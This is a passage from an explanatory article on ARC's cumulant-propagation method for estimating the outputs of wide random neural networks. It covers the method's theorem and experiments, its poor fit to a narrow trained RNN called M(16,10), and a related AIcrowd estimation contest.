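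A neuron's variance (its covariance with itself) doesn't shrink in this way, so the method calculates variances separately and more precisely. When K is odd, it also keeps one extra number that summarises the next order, such as the total variance when K = 1. ARC's researchers tested the method without these two adjustments and found that its error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

### The theorem and the experiment

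The main theorem compares the running time of this method with that of sampling. One run of an MLP of width n takes about n² multiplications per layer, and sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of about ε². For a fixed number of layers, sampling therefore takes time proportional to n²/ε². The best version of cumulant propagation reaches the same order of error in time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n.

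The saving comes with several conditions:

- The error is an average over random weights, so the theorem promises nothing about any one network.
- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
- ε² has to shrink at least as fast as 1/n², though no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.
- The activation functions are polynomials. ReLU isn't one, but ARC's researchers believe that they could extend the proof to cover it.

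The saving comes from storing the higher-order cumulants in compressed form. Without compression, the method only matches sampling, up to a constant factor. The theorem doesn't specify that constant, so we can't tell from it how wide a network has to be before the method outperforms sampling.

ARC's researchers tested this on ReLU networks, checking each estimate against the average of about 17 billion random runs. With 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions had lower error than sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the computation to reach the same error. These figures count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method is often slower than sampling in running time, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

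With 2 hidden layers, the advantage over sampling was a factor of around 1,000, but with 8 layers it disappeared once K reached 4.

### Whether the method carries over to M(16,10)

Going by size alone, M(16,10) looks like a bad case. ARC's researchers conjecture that the method's mean squared error, as a multiple of the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times

(L/n)^K,

where L is the number of hidden layers. In their experiments, the error did grow roughly in proportion to L^K at large depths. Unrolled over its ten steps, M(16,10) has 10 layers of 16 neurons, so L/n is 0.625. The table compares it with the network from the main experiment. It ignores the unknown constants, and its last two columns are rough calculations from the published formulas.

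| Highest order K | (4/256)^K | (10/16)^K | Random runs of M(16,10) with the same error | Random runs of M(16,10) with the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.00024 | 0.39 | 2.6 | 14 |
| 3 | 0.0000038 | 0.24 | 4 | 230 |
| 4 | 0.00000006 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 3,600 |

Each extra order reduces the error by a factor of 64 in the wide network but only by 1.6 in one shaped like M(16,10), while the computation required rises 16-fold. For M(16,10), extra computation would therefore be better used for random runs. The formula is a conjecture about random networks, and the experimental results match it closely only when the width is large. At small widths, the method can do worse than the table indicates. In tests of widths down to 16 neurons, it did poorly on narrow networks, especially deep ones, and sometimes got worse as K increased.

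In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd announced a contest on random networks, with a prize pool of at least $100,000, in the hope of finding better methods for deep networks. AIcrowd ranks entries by their error and the computation they use, and entries may use sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* describes the first phase's networks as 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, a depth-to-width ratio of 0.125. The contestant jamesrahenry reported that careful sampling was still the best approach in that phase. This is only one entrant's view, but a higher ratio makes the problem harder, and the ratio for M(16,10) is five times as high. The second phase uses networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, a much easier ratio of about 0.016, and accepts entries until 17 October.

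Training causes a separate difficulty. The method starts from the assumption that each neuron's value is roughly Gaussian, and trained neurons can be far from that. Neurons 2 and 4 provide a simple test. The method needs only a small change for an RNN: at each step, the new input adds Whi Whiᵀ to the covariance matrix, because it is independent of the hidden state. With the rounded weights and K = 2, the estimated average of the running maximum compares with the true average as follows:

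| Inputs read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.54 |
| Estimate | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.53 |

After one input, the stored maximum has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. It is never negative, so ReLU leaves it unchanged when neuron 2 takes it in. But the method approximates it with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, which would be negative about a quarter of the time. Applying ReLU to that Gaussian raises the mean from 0.40 to 0.48. After two inputs, the estimate is 14% too high.

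By the tenth input it is within 1% of the true value, but mostly because early overestimates cancel later underestimates. This match could easily disappear in a noisy copy of the network. We also couldn't infer much about accuracy from a correct average, because accuracy depends on where the largest numbers arrived.

The theorem also assumes that each layer's weights are independent, so that an error in one layer is unrelated to errors in the next. M(16,10) uses the same matrix ten times, so an error such as the 2% leak repeats in the same direction at every step and does not average out.

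The method estimates an average output, whereas accuracy depends on whether the highest logit is at the correct position, which is determined by the order of the inputs. ARC's researchers say that their method can often be adapted, with more work, to losses that depend on the input. For M(16,10), one could estimate the accuracy separately for each position of the second-largest number, but the inputs in each case would no longer be independent Gaussian draws.

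This is consistent with the paper, which lists narrow networks, very deep networks and trained networks among its open problems. M(16,10) is narrow, trained and deep for its width. When announcing the contest, ARC said estimating the behaviour of trained networks from their weights is hard "even for tiny models".

ARC hopes to extend the estimator to trained networks by giving it advice about which higher-order cumulants matter and updating that advice after each training step. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and each training step as an inductive step. The advice might, for example, be a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw.

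The isolated group in M(16,10) suggests what this might look like. An estimator could describe its 85 weights as a table of whole numbers plus small random deviations, then use the exact formulas for the whole numbers and treat the deviations statistically. Nobody has found such a table for the weights into the other 11 neurons.

Another possibility is to follow the two largest inputs exactly and use cumulants only for the other eight, though nobody seems to have tried this. With K = 2, it would take about 8,000 multiplications per step. Repeating it for each of the 90 arrangements of the two largest numbers would take as much computation as 2,500 random runs, which have a typical error of about 0.4 percentage points. The method would have to be at least that accurate to match them, and covering a range of sizes for the two numbers would take more computation still.

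ARC's leadership also regards the step to trained networks as the riskier part of the plan. In the 2026 essay *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds to the further bet that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. In M(16,10), ordinary training found the phenomenon, but researchers are still looking for an adequate explanation.
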